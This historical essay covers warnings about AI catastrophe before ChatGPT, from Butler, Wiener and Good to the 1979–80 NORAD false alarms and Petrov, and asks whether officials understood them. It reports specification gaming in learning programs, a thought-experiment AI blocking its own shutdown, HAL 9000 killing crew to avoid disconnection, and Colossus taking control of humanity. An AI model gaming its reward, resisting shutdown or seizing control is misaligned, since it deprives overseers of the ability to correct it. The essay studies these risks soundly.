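# What soldiers, science-fiction writers and policy analysts said about AI catastrophe before ChatGPT, and whether governments understood

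## What counted as an AI catastrophe, and how to tell whether officials understood it

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes mass death, nuclear war or a lasting loss of human control over events. People worried about it long before machines could hold a conversation. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that governments requested at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, traces the fear of losing control back to founding figures of computing such as Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. In the decades that followed, soldiers, novelists, film-makers and policy analysts described their own versions of the danger, and some of these reached presidents, ministers and legislators. It is harder to tell whether those officials understood them.

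The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 is a natural dividing line because it put generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code on request, in front of the general public. Such systems existed earlier, but "before generative AI" is convenient shorthand for the years before the release. Kelsey Piper and a co-author concluded on the blog Planned Obsolescence that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. An official who spoke about dangerous AI in 2023 may have been reacting to the news, whereas one who spoke about it in 2017 had to get the idea from somewhere else.

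### Three kinds of disaster

People who gave warnings feared different things. Some feared loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a machine that acts against their wishes. Bengio and colleagues add that regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. They report that some experts think the outcome could be as bad as human extinction, while others find the whole idea implausible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts cases in which people passively give control away as well as cases in which AI systems actively undermine it. Bengio and colleagues use the term for the active kind and discuss over-reliance on machines separately. This difference matters for old warnings because an army could lose control gradually by handing its decisions to computers one at a time.

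Other warnings were about wars started by mistake. A computer might report missiles that are not there, or two automated defences might respond to each other faster than any officer can step in. Even a fairly simple machine with a bad sensor could cause such a war. The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, which means the machine cannot take a given action until a person approves it. How well this works depends on what the person does in the few minutes available. Bengio and colleagues cite research on aviation and monitoring tasks in which people followed wrong advice from automated systems and overlooked problems that the systems had failed to flag. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a slower route to such a war, in which military competition rushes governments into giving AI systems the power to decide.

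Another kind of catastrophe is deliberate misuse, where someone uses AI to do something terrible and it works exactly as they want. The standard modern example, which *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* also gives, is a terrorist who uses AI to make a deadly pathogen.

Researchers also sort these dangers in other ways. Bengio and colleagues divide them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* uses four categories, including separate ones for races between rivals and for careless organisations. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares a number of such schemes and finds the choice of categories fairly subjective. Neither of the first two lists has a separate category for accidental war. It deserves one for the Cold War decades, because people in charge of nuclear weapons then had the most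 practical reason to think about computer failure.

Fear of losing control usually concerns machines much more capable than those in use at the time, and two terms for such machines are easy to confuse. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people do. A superintelligence far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. In Good's "intelligence explosion", a machine able to design better machines would start a rapid, self-feeding rise in machine intelligence, so the step from AGI to superintelligence might be short.

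The term AGI has an early connection with defence. Gubrud's 1997 paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, used it to argue that the technology had implications "far beyond the Pentagon's current vision" of future war, but hardly anyone noticed. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that his former employee Shane Legg suggested the same phrase for a book title some years later. Goertzel says he learned of Gubrud's paper only afterwards. Confusion between AGI and superintelligence persists in military writing. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the Marine Corps University's press, treats them as the same thing. This skips a step in the argument, because a reader who equates the two has no reason to ask how a machine only as able as a person would become one that nobody could stop.

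### Harm without malice

The AI catastrophe that most worries researchers starts from a misspecified goal, an instruction that a machine carries out as stated, with results its makers did not want. The machine need not feel any resentment, unlike the robots in the familiar film version, which wake up, resent their makers and rebel.

A small example occurred in Los Angeles in December 2017, when the Skirball Fire closed the 405 freeway and drivers turned to navigation apps for another route. According to KPCC's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017), officials said the apps had sent some drivers into neighbourhoods that were burning and under evacuation orders. The apps choose routes based on speed, distance, traffic and the type of road. Nobody had sent them the borders of the evacuation zone, so, as KPCC suggested, they may have rated empty streets in the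 fire's path as good routes. A city council motion, reported by MyNewsLA, also said the data showed no traffic there. Neither account came from the engineers who built the apps, so this explanation is only a reasonable inference. Waze, one of the companies involved, told reporters that it was working with the city and had marked about 150 road segments as closed while the fires were moving very fast (Carrier Management, 2017).

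No one meant to harm those drivers. "Find the quickest way" is almost always a sensible instruction, but it had no exception for fire, which any human passenger would have added without thinking.

Laboratories have produced many purer cases, and *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects around 60 of them from programs that learn by trial and reward. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block upside down, without stacking anything. In a boat-racing game, the designers gave points for hitting green blocks along the course to encourage the program to head for the finish. The program steered the boat in circles and hit the same blocks again and again. Krakovna and colleagues blame the description of the task,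 since the learning method had worked as it should. They also warn that a better learning program may find an intricate way to satisfy a slightly wrong instruction where a worse one would have missed it, so improving the program can make the same mistake in the instruction more dangerous.

An AI can also learn the wrong lesson from a correct instruction. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained by rewarding it for collecting a coin, which was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

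Officials who expect a revolt like the ones in films will look for hostile machines and may be reassured if they find none. If they understand the problem studied in laboratories, that a system can be given a misspecified goal, they will ask who wrote the instruction, what it leaves out, and whether a person can still stop the system once the omission shows.

### Four tests of understanding

A decision-maker here is someone who can commit a government to action: a head of government, minister, legislator, senior official or senior officer. Four tests apply to each. Did the warning reach them? Did they take it seriously, as something that might happen and deserved time? Could they explain, step by step, how the harm would come about? And did they act, by giving an order, passing a law, spending money or commissioning a study?

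An official can pass the test of hearing a warning and still fail the test of explaining it. Imagine a defence minister whose staff give her a paper about a computer that manages military supplies. According to the paper, if the computer is instructed to keep supplies moving at all costs, it might block attempts to switch it off, because it can't move anything while it is off. The minister reads the paper, worries about it and raises it in cabinet. A month later, a member of parliament asks her in committee how such a computer could endanger anyone. She replies that an enemy might hack it, and announces a programme of better encryption. Hacking is a real danger, but the paper concerned a system that nobody had hacked, and better encryption would not stop that system from blocking a shutdown.

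Officials could understand the danger without believing it was likely. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios in the current evidence, but still recommends continued monitoring. An official in 1985 or 2015 who could describe the mechanism correctly but judged the danger remote would pass the test of explaining. Inaction alone is weak evidence about whether officials understood, because a person may understand a danger and decide that other things come first.

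### What counts as evidence

Quotations are the most plentiful evidence, but they are among the least reliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine printed a prediction by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away. Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original sources of many early AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that Minsky had vehemently denied saying this and later called the quotation made up. The article also contained plain errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Genuine quotations can also mislead. Writers often cite the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1960 forecast that within twenty years machines could do any work a man can do, but Simon went on to say that people would keep an advantage in several kinds of job.

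Politicians' remarks need even more careful reading, since an aide may have written them. A president can call AI an existential danger in a speech without being able to explain how the danger would arise.

Records that officials made while governing are better evidence of what they understood. A hearing transcript includes follow-up questions, at which point someone repeating a borrowed phrase tends to have nothing to add. To issue a directive, officials have to define their terms and decide who must do what. A budget line shows that they funded one thing over others that people wanted, and the terms of a commissioned study show what its sponsors thought they did not know. None of these records is conclusive. Agencies also commission studies to postpone decisions, and a department may fund research on a system's safety only because it wants to use the system sooner.

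Governments could act on expert advice about AI, as two early cases show. In 1966 an American advisory committee reported that there was no prospect of useful machine translation of scientific text, and the US government cancelled its funding for translation projects. James Lighthill's 1973 report led the British government to end support for AI research in all but two universities, according to one of the histories Muehlhauser consulted. Both reports concluded that the machines did not work well enough, so for officials who remembered them, the established risk of AI was that it would disappoint.

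Much of the American record comes from a few institutions. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, was founded in 1958 as ARPA and was a main funder of early AI. RAND is a research institute that grew out of work for the US Air Force and advises the government on defence and other policy. In 1965 it published an early and severe critique of AI by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. JASON is an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, mostly on defence. Congressional committees question officials in public, draft laws and decide how much money departments may spend, so their hearings and reports are unusually good evidence of what legislators asked and what answers they got.

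### Old warnings and hindsight

A reader who knows about ChatGPT will find old warnings more impressive than a reader in 1965 could have. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 psychology paper, measured this effect. He gave students a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some students were not told how the war ended. Others read one extra sentence that presented one of the outcomes, often falsely, as what had happened. On average, students who were not told an ending gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance, and those told the British had won gave it 57 per cent. Across several such stories, being told an outcome raised its estimated likelihood in all 24 comparisons and roughly doubled the odds. It also changed which facts seemed important, and students were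 largely unaware of the influence.

In *Hindsight bias*, Fischhoff credits Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of Pearl Harbor as an early influence on the research on hindsight bias. Her study examined how critics had blamed commanders for missing signals buried in noise before the attack. She wrote, "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear."

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants in 2021, and two failures, one of them in 2025. *Can knowledge of election results change recall of our predictions?* calls hindsight bias robust, citing other kinds of study on medical diagnoses, jury decisions, public policy and elections. The direction of the error is therefore fairly well established, but the doubling of the odds is best read as the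 result of one set of experiments.

Selection makes the problem worse, because people remember and reprint the warnings that now look good. Muehlhauser examined a collection of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI and found that about 70 per cent came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and the subjects of one interview series. The contractors who assembled the collection worked with an institute whose circle overlapped with those futurists, and he suspected that they had collected the forecasts that were easy for them to find. Anyone who gathers old warnings about AI from fiction or government files runs the same risk.

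Some of the early forecasts failed. Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Good guessed in 1962 that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his estimate for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. Others disagreed with him at the time. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, considered in 1963 what would happen if machines became smarter than people and started to take over, and judged the problem a long way off, if it ever came. In a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years and 42 per cent thought it would take more than fifty.

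An official who followed this debate in the 1960s or 1970s had sound reasons to reject Good's timetable, which proved wrong. But Good also argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off a rapid rise in intelligence. That argument does not depend on when someone builds the machine, so an official who rejected the date still had to answer it.

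## Norbert Wiener's warning of 1960 and the fiction behind it

Fiction writers described dangerous intelligent machines long before anyone could build one. *TASRA* (2023), a survey of the harms AI could do to whole societies, credits the English novelist Samuel Butler and the Czech playwright Karel Čapek with recognising the danger before Turing, Wiener and Good. Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He cited Butler in his 1960 warning but illustrated its central idea with tales about magic.

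### Rebellious robots and literal-minded magic

In 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Butler wrote the essay "Darwin Among the Machines". As the historian Stephen Mihm summarizes it in the Taipei Times, the essay argues that people keep giving machines more power and better ways of regulating themselves, and that people will end up standing to machines as horses and dogs now stand to people. People lose control without a battle, through a long series of improvements, each of which they wanted. Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country whose inhabitants accepted this argument and reversed the development of machines.

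In Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", a factory makes increasingly lifelike artificial workers, until they decide that they are superior to their makers and kill them in battle. This is a slave revolt, so the story only works if the robots have pride and wishes of their own. Many later writers copied it. *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, a survey of science fiction from the early computer age, lists machines that become conscious and turn on their makers as an early theme.

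Isaac Asimov mocked the fear behind such plots as the "Frankenstein complex". From 1942 his robots obeyed three laws. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two. Many of his stories show these sensible rules going wrong. In "Runaround" (1942), two men on Mercury need selenium, and one of them casually orders a robot to fetch some from a pool. The pool is dangerous, and the robot's makers had strengthened its self-protection because it was expensive. At a certain distance the weak order and the strong self-protection cancel out, so the robot runs in circles while the men run out of time. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), computers that manage the world economy apply the first law to humanity as a whole and quietly take charge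 of people for their own good.

Obedience also causes the trouble in the tales of magic. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), a man wishes on a charm for £200. Soon afterwards an official comes from the factory where his son works, tells him that machinery has killed the young man, and gives him £200 in consolation. The father gets what he asked for, but in a way he would never have accepted. In the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, which Goethe popularised, a boy enchants a broom to carry water without setting a limit, and nearly drowns because he does not know how to stop it.

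### Why Wiener thought machines could escape control

Wiener first gave his warning in a lecture in Chicago on 27 December 1959, and *Science* printed it the following May. He had been thinking about the subject for years. *On the history of Ludwig von Bertalanffy's "General Systemology"* quotes an earlier passage in which he called the dominance of machines, as Butler imagined it, an immediate problem and no longer a metaphor. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what someone has put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it is doing.

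His main evidence against this was a program at IBM that played checkers, or draughts. A simple game-playing program gives every possible move a score, such as

score = (a × pieces gained) + (b × freedom of movement) + …

where the programmer chooses the weights a, b and so on. The program then plays the move with the highest score. A learning program also goes back over the games it has played, works out which weights go with winning, and continues with those. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this the checkers program was clearly better than the man who had programmed it. The man had supplied the list of factors, but he had not chosen the final weights and could not foresee the tactics.

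Wiener next argued that people could lose control even of a machine less intelligent than they are, if it acted faster than they could respond. He accepted that they might eventually understand anything a machine did, but possibly long after it had finished. A driver who sees a wall too late will hit it, however good the brakes are. An off switch does not solve the problem, because the operator has to know when to use it. Wiener compared an operator without this knowledge to a patient whose muscles are healthy but who cannot stand up because he cannot feel the position of his body. If the sorcerer's apprentice had needed to look up the right spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. In Wiener's industrial example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might go bankrupt, with an enormous stock of bottles he could not sell, before he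 learned that he should have stopped six months earlier.

Wiener concluded from this, in a passage researchers still quote, that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt in time "had better be quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want. This is the problem of the misspecified goal, and he stated it in full at a time when his best example was a program for a board game.

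Wiener also made a weaker argument, based on slavery. Slave-owners want slaves who are both intelligent and completely obedient, which he said was impossible. He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have controlled their less intelligent Roman masters. But those slaves had wishes of their own before they were bought, and Wiener gave no reason to think that a machine would acquire any.

### The machine that learned from war games

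Wiener's most serious example was military. He thought that learning machines might well come to decide when to press the button in a nuclear war, and that simpler automatic devices were probably in use already. (The record of computers in nuclear command belongs to the 1970s and 1980s.)

A learning machine needs many games to learn from. Wiener pointed out that nobody could train one on real nuclear wars, because enough wars to be useful would probably wipe out humanity. Weapons would also change too quickly for old wars to be a guide. The programmers would have to use war games, as armies do when they train officers, and somebody would have to write rules for deciding who had won.

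Suppose the rules give one point for each enemy missile base destroyed and take one away for each base lost. The planners leave cities out of the score because every officer knows the missiles are there to protect them. The machine first tries a cautious policy. It destroys five enemy bases and loses four of its own, which scores 1 point, and no city is hit. Then it tries a sudden attack with everything it has. It destroys ten bases and loses six, which scores 4 points, but the enemy's remaining missiles destroy every large city at home. After thousands of games, the machine attacks early and at full strength because that scores higher. Wiener called such an outcome a "nominal victory on points" and said that a country might not survive it.

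The machine in this example is neither faulty nor hostile. Its designers might not notice the problem if, as Wiener thought, automatic programming hides from them many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions. In a real crisis, the officers would have minutes to decide whether to overrule a system with a long record of winning, and they could not recall a missile after launch. A human in the loop would help only if that person could tell in those minutes that the score had left something out.

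The planners could add cities to the score. They would then have to decide how many bases a city is worth, and they might learn what else they had forgotten only by watching the machine play. Careful exercises would catch many such mistakes if somebody looked at the whole result and not just the points. Wiener's example shows that a country could build a dangerous war machine without making any engineering errors, but not that a safe one is impossible.

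### Arthur Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints passages in which he insists that a machine is not a genie and has no will. He argues that, apart from an occasional malfunction, a machine puts out only what people have put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from the programmer's by rules he has laid down. Samuel wrote that to think otherwise is to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

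Samuel's point about will is a good answer to *R.U.R.* and to Wiener's argument from slavery. It does not answer the war game or the bottle factory, where the machine faithfully carries out an instruction. Samuel also conceded much of what Wiener needed when he allowed for subsidiary intentions, because the danger lies in the consequent steps that the author of an instruction has not thought through. "Nothing comes out which has not been put in" is true in the sense that a machine follows its program, but programmers do not always know what their program will do.

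Samuel's own research was evidence for this. He reported in the abstract of *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a program could learn in 8 or 10 hours to play better than its author. It started with the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of factors whose proper weights nobody knew. The Edinburgh computer scientist Donald Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, said that this result had helped to discredit the cruder forms of "you only get out what you put in". Good (1962) called a similar saying a cliché of computing conferences, but acknowledged that it had been useful for explaining the computers of the day.

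Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) described the subject as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly twenty years later, commenting on an older paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and called Wiener's fears largely unjustified. He had some evidence by then, since computers had spread through offices and done a great deal of good. He also accused Wiener's followers of blaming computers for human failings.

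The two men agreed more than this last complaint suggests. In the older paper, from about 1952, Wiener had written that machines were dangerous as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not because they had any independent will. Samuel quoted the sentence and said its conclusion was still valid. But the owner of the bottle factory and the people who wrote the war game have exactly those shortcomings.

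### Turing's prediction and Good's argument

Turing had already gone further in 1951 than Wiener did in 1960. In a talk in Manchester he said that once machines could think they would soon surpass people, and that at some stage we should expect them to take control, as in *Erewhon*. In a BBC broadcast the same year he considered turning off the power at strategic moments, but thought that even if this worked people would feel greatly humbled. Goncalves (2020), a thesis on Turing's thought, says the future he foresaw can be read as a dystopia as easily as a utopia. Turing argued that machines would surpass people because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, but he did not explain why they would use that advantage to take control.

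I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing at Bletchley Park during the war, worked out how machines might pull ahead very quickly. According to Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, his interest grew out of artificial neural networks, which imitate the connections between brain cells. IBM had asked him in 1960 to assess an early one, the Perceptron. He gave talks on the idea in 1962 and 1963 and then published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which most writers date to 1965. The argument runs as follows:

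1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
4. The better machine could do the same, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

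The third step is fairly strong. If people managed to design the first such machine, a machine far better at design should be able to improve on it. The fourth step also assumes that improvements do not become much harder to find as machines get better. If the first redesign added 10 points of ability and each later one added half as much as the one before, the total gain would never reach 20 points, and progress would slow almost to a halt. Good did not prove that improvements would stay large enough to avoid this, and nobody has proved the opposite. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge later made the idea of an intelligence explosion famous as the "singularity".

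Barrat points out that people who quote the argument usually omit the paper's opening sentence, which says that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. They also usually omit the condition in Good's claim that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good did not explain how to make it docile, although Wiener's paper had shown why that would be hard. An official who read only the first page would have found a recommendation to build the machine quickly. Good's assistant told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, and in 1998 Good wrote in an unpublished note that he suspected such a machine would lead to human extinction.

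### *2001* and *The Year 2000*

Good also advised Stanley Kubrick on supercomputers for the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Its computer, HAL 9000, runs a spaceship and kills most of the crew after learning that two of the astronauts are thinking of disconnecting it. The film says little about why HAL malfunctions in the first place, so someone who saw only the film could easily take HAL for simply a murderer. Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name explains that HAL's designers built it to report accurately, and that its superiors then ordered it to hide the purpose of the mission from the crew. HAL cannot do both, and the threat of being switched off makes the conflict worse. That explanation is much closer to Asimov and Wiener than to Čapek.

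Professional forecasters were also writing about very capable computers. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had worked at RAND, published *The Year 2000* in 1967 with Anthony Wiener (not Norbert). They thought computers would probably match or surpass some human intellectual abilities by the end of the century, and they left open what the limits would be. Kahn's readers included people in government, so the idea of very capable machines was respectable among defence analysts by the late 1960s. But officials could not learn from a forecast of computers' abilities how the machines might cause harm.

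### Michie's poll

Other computer scientists were divided over whether to worry. Michie, who had also been at Bletchley Park, published the results of the 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence in *Nature* on 23 February 1973. They disagreed widely about when machines would match adult human intelligence. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* reports that they split roughly between calling the risk of a machine takeover negligible and calling it substantial, while far fewer chose "overwhelming".

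The paper gives little detail on how the respondents were chosen, so the result cannot be generalized to the whole profession. The question was also vague. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023), a history based on conference archives, gives its wording as the "risk of an ultimate 'take-over'". This sets no date, so some of those who answered "substantial" may have been thinking of a distant century. Even so, AI researchers clearly had not settled on Samuel's view that AI was no threat.

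### Did anyone in government respond?

Wiener had cut himself off from the officials who most needed to hear him. During the war he had worked on predicting the paths of aircraft for anti-aircraft guns. In January 1947 *The Atlantic Monthly* printed a letter in which he refused to send a scientist at an aircraft company a wartime report that would have helped with guided missiles. He said he would publish nothing more that could do damage in the hands of militarists. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) quotes his later explanation that he had decided to turn from the greatest secrecy to the greatest publicity. He also spoke to trade union leaders about automatic factories. Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* reproduces a passage in which he complains that union officials were quite unprepared for the larger political and technical questions.

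Wiener did get publicity, but much of it concerned jobs or evil machines. A newspaper report reposted by Afflictor gave his forecast that robot factories would take over routine production within 10 or 20 years, and sooner if there was a war with Russia. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new* reproduces the headline "Machines That Think Held Evil", and another from 1960 in which IBM experts deny that electronic brains will take over the world. *The New York Times* asked Wiener for an essay in 1949, and he wrote in it that machines would do what we asked and not what we ought to have asked. The editor turned down two drafts and wanted to combine them, but Wiener refused. John Markoff wrote about the essay in the same newspaper decades later, in an article reposted by BeyondTHC. Burck's *Will the computer outwit man* (1964) brought the question in its title to the business readers of *Fortune*.

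These accounts of Wiener's 1960 paper describe newspaper stories and Samuel's rebuttal, but no reply from a minister, legislator, officer or agency. This is only weak evidence that officials ignored him, because the accounts are about scientists and the press, and a reply may sit unread in a government archive. People in Washington could have seen the paper. The news section of *Science* begins on the page where Wiener's article ends, with a report on Senator Henry Jackson's subcommittee, which was studying how presidents make national policy. The same issue reported that the House of Representatives had cut the National Science Foundation's budget. The first test, whether any decision-maker heard the warning, remains open, and nothing suggests that anyone passed the other three.

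Wiener also gave officials very little to act on, since he offered them no law to propose or test to order. He asked scientists to keep re-examining where their work was leading, and he doubted that faster progress was always better. His later book *God & Golem, Inc.* repeated that machines would not free people from having to think. The Marginalian (2019) quotes its warning that the future would not be "a comfortable hammock" with robot slaves waiting on people.

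Good's links with government were closer. He had worked for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, until 1959. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* points to a note thanking a typist at "IDA", probably the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon. People in defence research therefore had access to the idea of an intelligence explosion from the beginning, although the note is no evidence that anyone senior read the paper.

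The researchers and officials came closest to meeting at a conference that Michie organised at the Villa Serbelloni in Italy in June 1972, with money from the Rockefeller Foundation. Powell lists the ten men who took part, including Robert Taylor of Xerox, who had spent five years at ARPA, the agency that became DARPA. Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, came as a layman with a personal interest, but as a hereditary peer he could also sit in the House of Lords. The dangers they discussed included cut-throat international competition, computers that would help political megalomaniacs, and "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems", which had been one of Wiener's main points.

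They agreed on no action. The AI pioneer John McCarthy said that it was too early to speculate, which Powell considers disingenuous, since the group had just spent days speculating and had research funding to protect. But McCarthy also had sincere doubts. He had told Michie before the meeting that machines more intelligent than people in every way were probably possible, but that they depended on discoveries nobody had made and might take five years or five hundred. That uncertainty is a good reason not to announce a date, but it does not justify waiting, because it might have taken only five years. A year later, in his memo *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973), McCarthy wrote that machines would eventually do any intellectual task people can do, only faster and more reliably. He also warned that any government policy for supporting the field, ARPA's in particular,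 would disappoint if it ignored the state of the science. Michie had wanted more from the conference, and he began to take his questions to historians and politicians instead.

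## WarGames, President Reagan and computers in nuclear command

In June 1983 President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a military computer of the kind Wiener had feared almost starts a nuclear war. The film's warnings were that outsiders could break into military computers and that a machine with authority to launch missiles could start a war. Fifteen months later Reagan signed a directive on computer security, which dealt with break-ins but not with giving machines authority to launch missiles.

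### Doomsday machines in strategy and fiction

Herman Kahn described the most extreme form of automated war in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). In his "Doomsday Machine", a computer is connected to hundreds of sensors and enough explosives to destroy all human life. If it detects, say, five nuclear explosions over the United States, it detonates the explosives, and nobody can stop it.

Kahn did not want the Doomsday Machine built, but used it to test the belief that the best deterrent is the most frightening and most certain one. By that standard the machine is excellent, since it does not depend on anyone's nerve and an enemy cannot hope to survive it. Kahn objected that if deterrence failed, or somebody made a mistake, it would kill too many people too automatically. Almost everyone he asked rejected the idea. The exceptions were some scientists and engineers who cared only about making deterrence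 as effective as possible and, like the planners in Wiener's war game, did not take human lives into account.

Stanley Kubrick borrowed the device for his comedy *Dr. Strangelove* (1964). An American general goes mad and sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union, which has just finished a doomsday machine but has not yet announced it, so it deters nobody. The Americans recall or lose every bomber except one. Its attack sets off the machine, and nobody can then stop the war the general started.

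In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970 as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the American president hands control of the country's missiles to a computer sealed in a mountain, where nobody can tamper with it. Colossus discovers that the Soviet Union has a similar machine and demands a connection to it. When the two governments cut the connection, the machines launch missiles until the governments restore it. Colossus then takes charge of humanity and announces that war is over. Its makers lose control because they misspecified its goal, not because of an intruder or a malfunction. They had built it to prevent war but had not specified that people should remain free.

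### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Real warning computers had much less power than Colossus, but they did report attacks that were not happening. On 9 November 1979, the displays at NORAD, the American and Canadian command in Colorado that watches for missiles, showed a full-scale Soviet strike. Operators had seen false warnings before, but *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that this one had the unmistakable pattern of an attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles.

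The false warning of a Soviet missile attack looked convincing because it was a simulation. Congress's auditors at the GAO reported in 1981 that test data had entered the live warning system by accident. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) traces the data to software for simulating attacks. Bomber and missile forces went on full alert, according to Kimball (2019), and the airborne emergency command post took off. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found that the sensors had detected nothing, and ended the alert within minutes.

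Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Jimmy Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that three false alarms that year came from one faulty component of the NORAD computer system. The first, on 28 May, lasted six seconds, and nobody believed it. The second, on 3 June, lasted about half an hour. Engineers then changed the program to recognise the error if it recurred, but the new program did not immediately recognise a similar error on 6 June.

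NORAD's computer continually sent test messages to other command posts to show that the lines were working. These had the same form as a real warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. When a chip failed, twos replaced some of the zeros. Officers became suspicious because the numbers kept changing, different command posts saw different ones, and the sensors again showed nothing. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that some bomber crews still ran to their aircraft and started the engines on 6 June. The chip cost 46 cents, and the GAO testified in 1985 that fixing it, along with the test procedures and facilities, had cost more than $16 million.

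During one of these alarms, an aide telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. and woke him to report a huge attack. Kimball dates the call to 3 June 1980 and gives the number of missiles as 2,200, which would fit a fault that produced twos. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979.

People still disagree about how dangerous these alarms were. The GAO testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the alarms for the Armed Services Committee, and the defence commentator Huessy, in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report Debunking the Claim that False Warnings*, uses their report to argue that the alarms did not nearly lead to war. Brown took a similar view. Time quotes him telling Carter that the automated parts of the system might mislead from time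 to time, but that there was "no chance" anyone would take an irreversible step because of ambiguous computer data.

The evidence supports Brown's account of what happened, since people caught every error before anyone launched anything. His "no chance" is harder to accept, because the officers had time to check and there was no Soviet crisis to make an attack seem likely. In a crisis, they would have been more likely to believe the screen. The Soviet leadership was also worried, and Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

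In his memo to the president, written three years before *WarGames*, Defence Secretary Brown said that early-warning computers would make mistakes and named human judgement as the safeguard. He passes the tests of hearing and acting, and also the test of explaining how a faulty computer could lead towards war.

### Petrov and Perimeter

The best-known Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, less than four months after *WarGames* opened. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had registered on the satellites as rocket flames. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, that he did not trust the new system, and that radar operators had not confirmed the launches.

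Petrov could not launch anything. His job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and nobody knows what they would have done if he had said yes, so the common claim that he saved the world is too strong. But his report may have mattered a great deal, because they would have had only minutes to decide, at a time when Soviet leaders feared an American attack. His report depended on knowledge of what a real first strike would look like, which the computer lacked.

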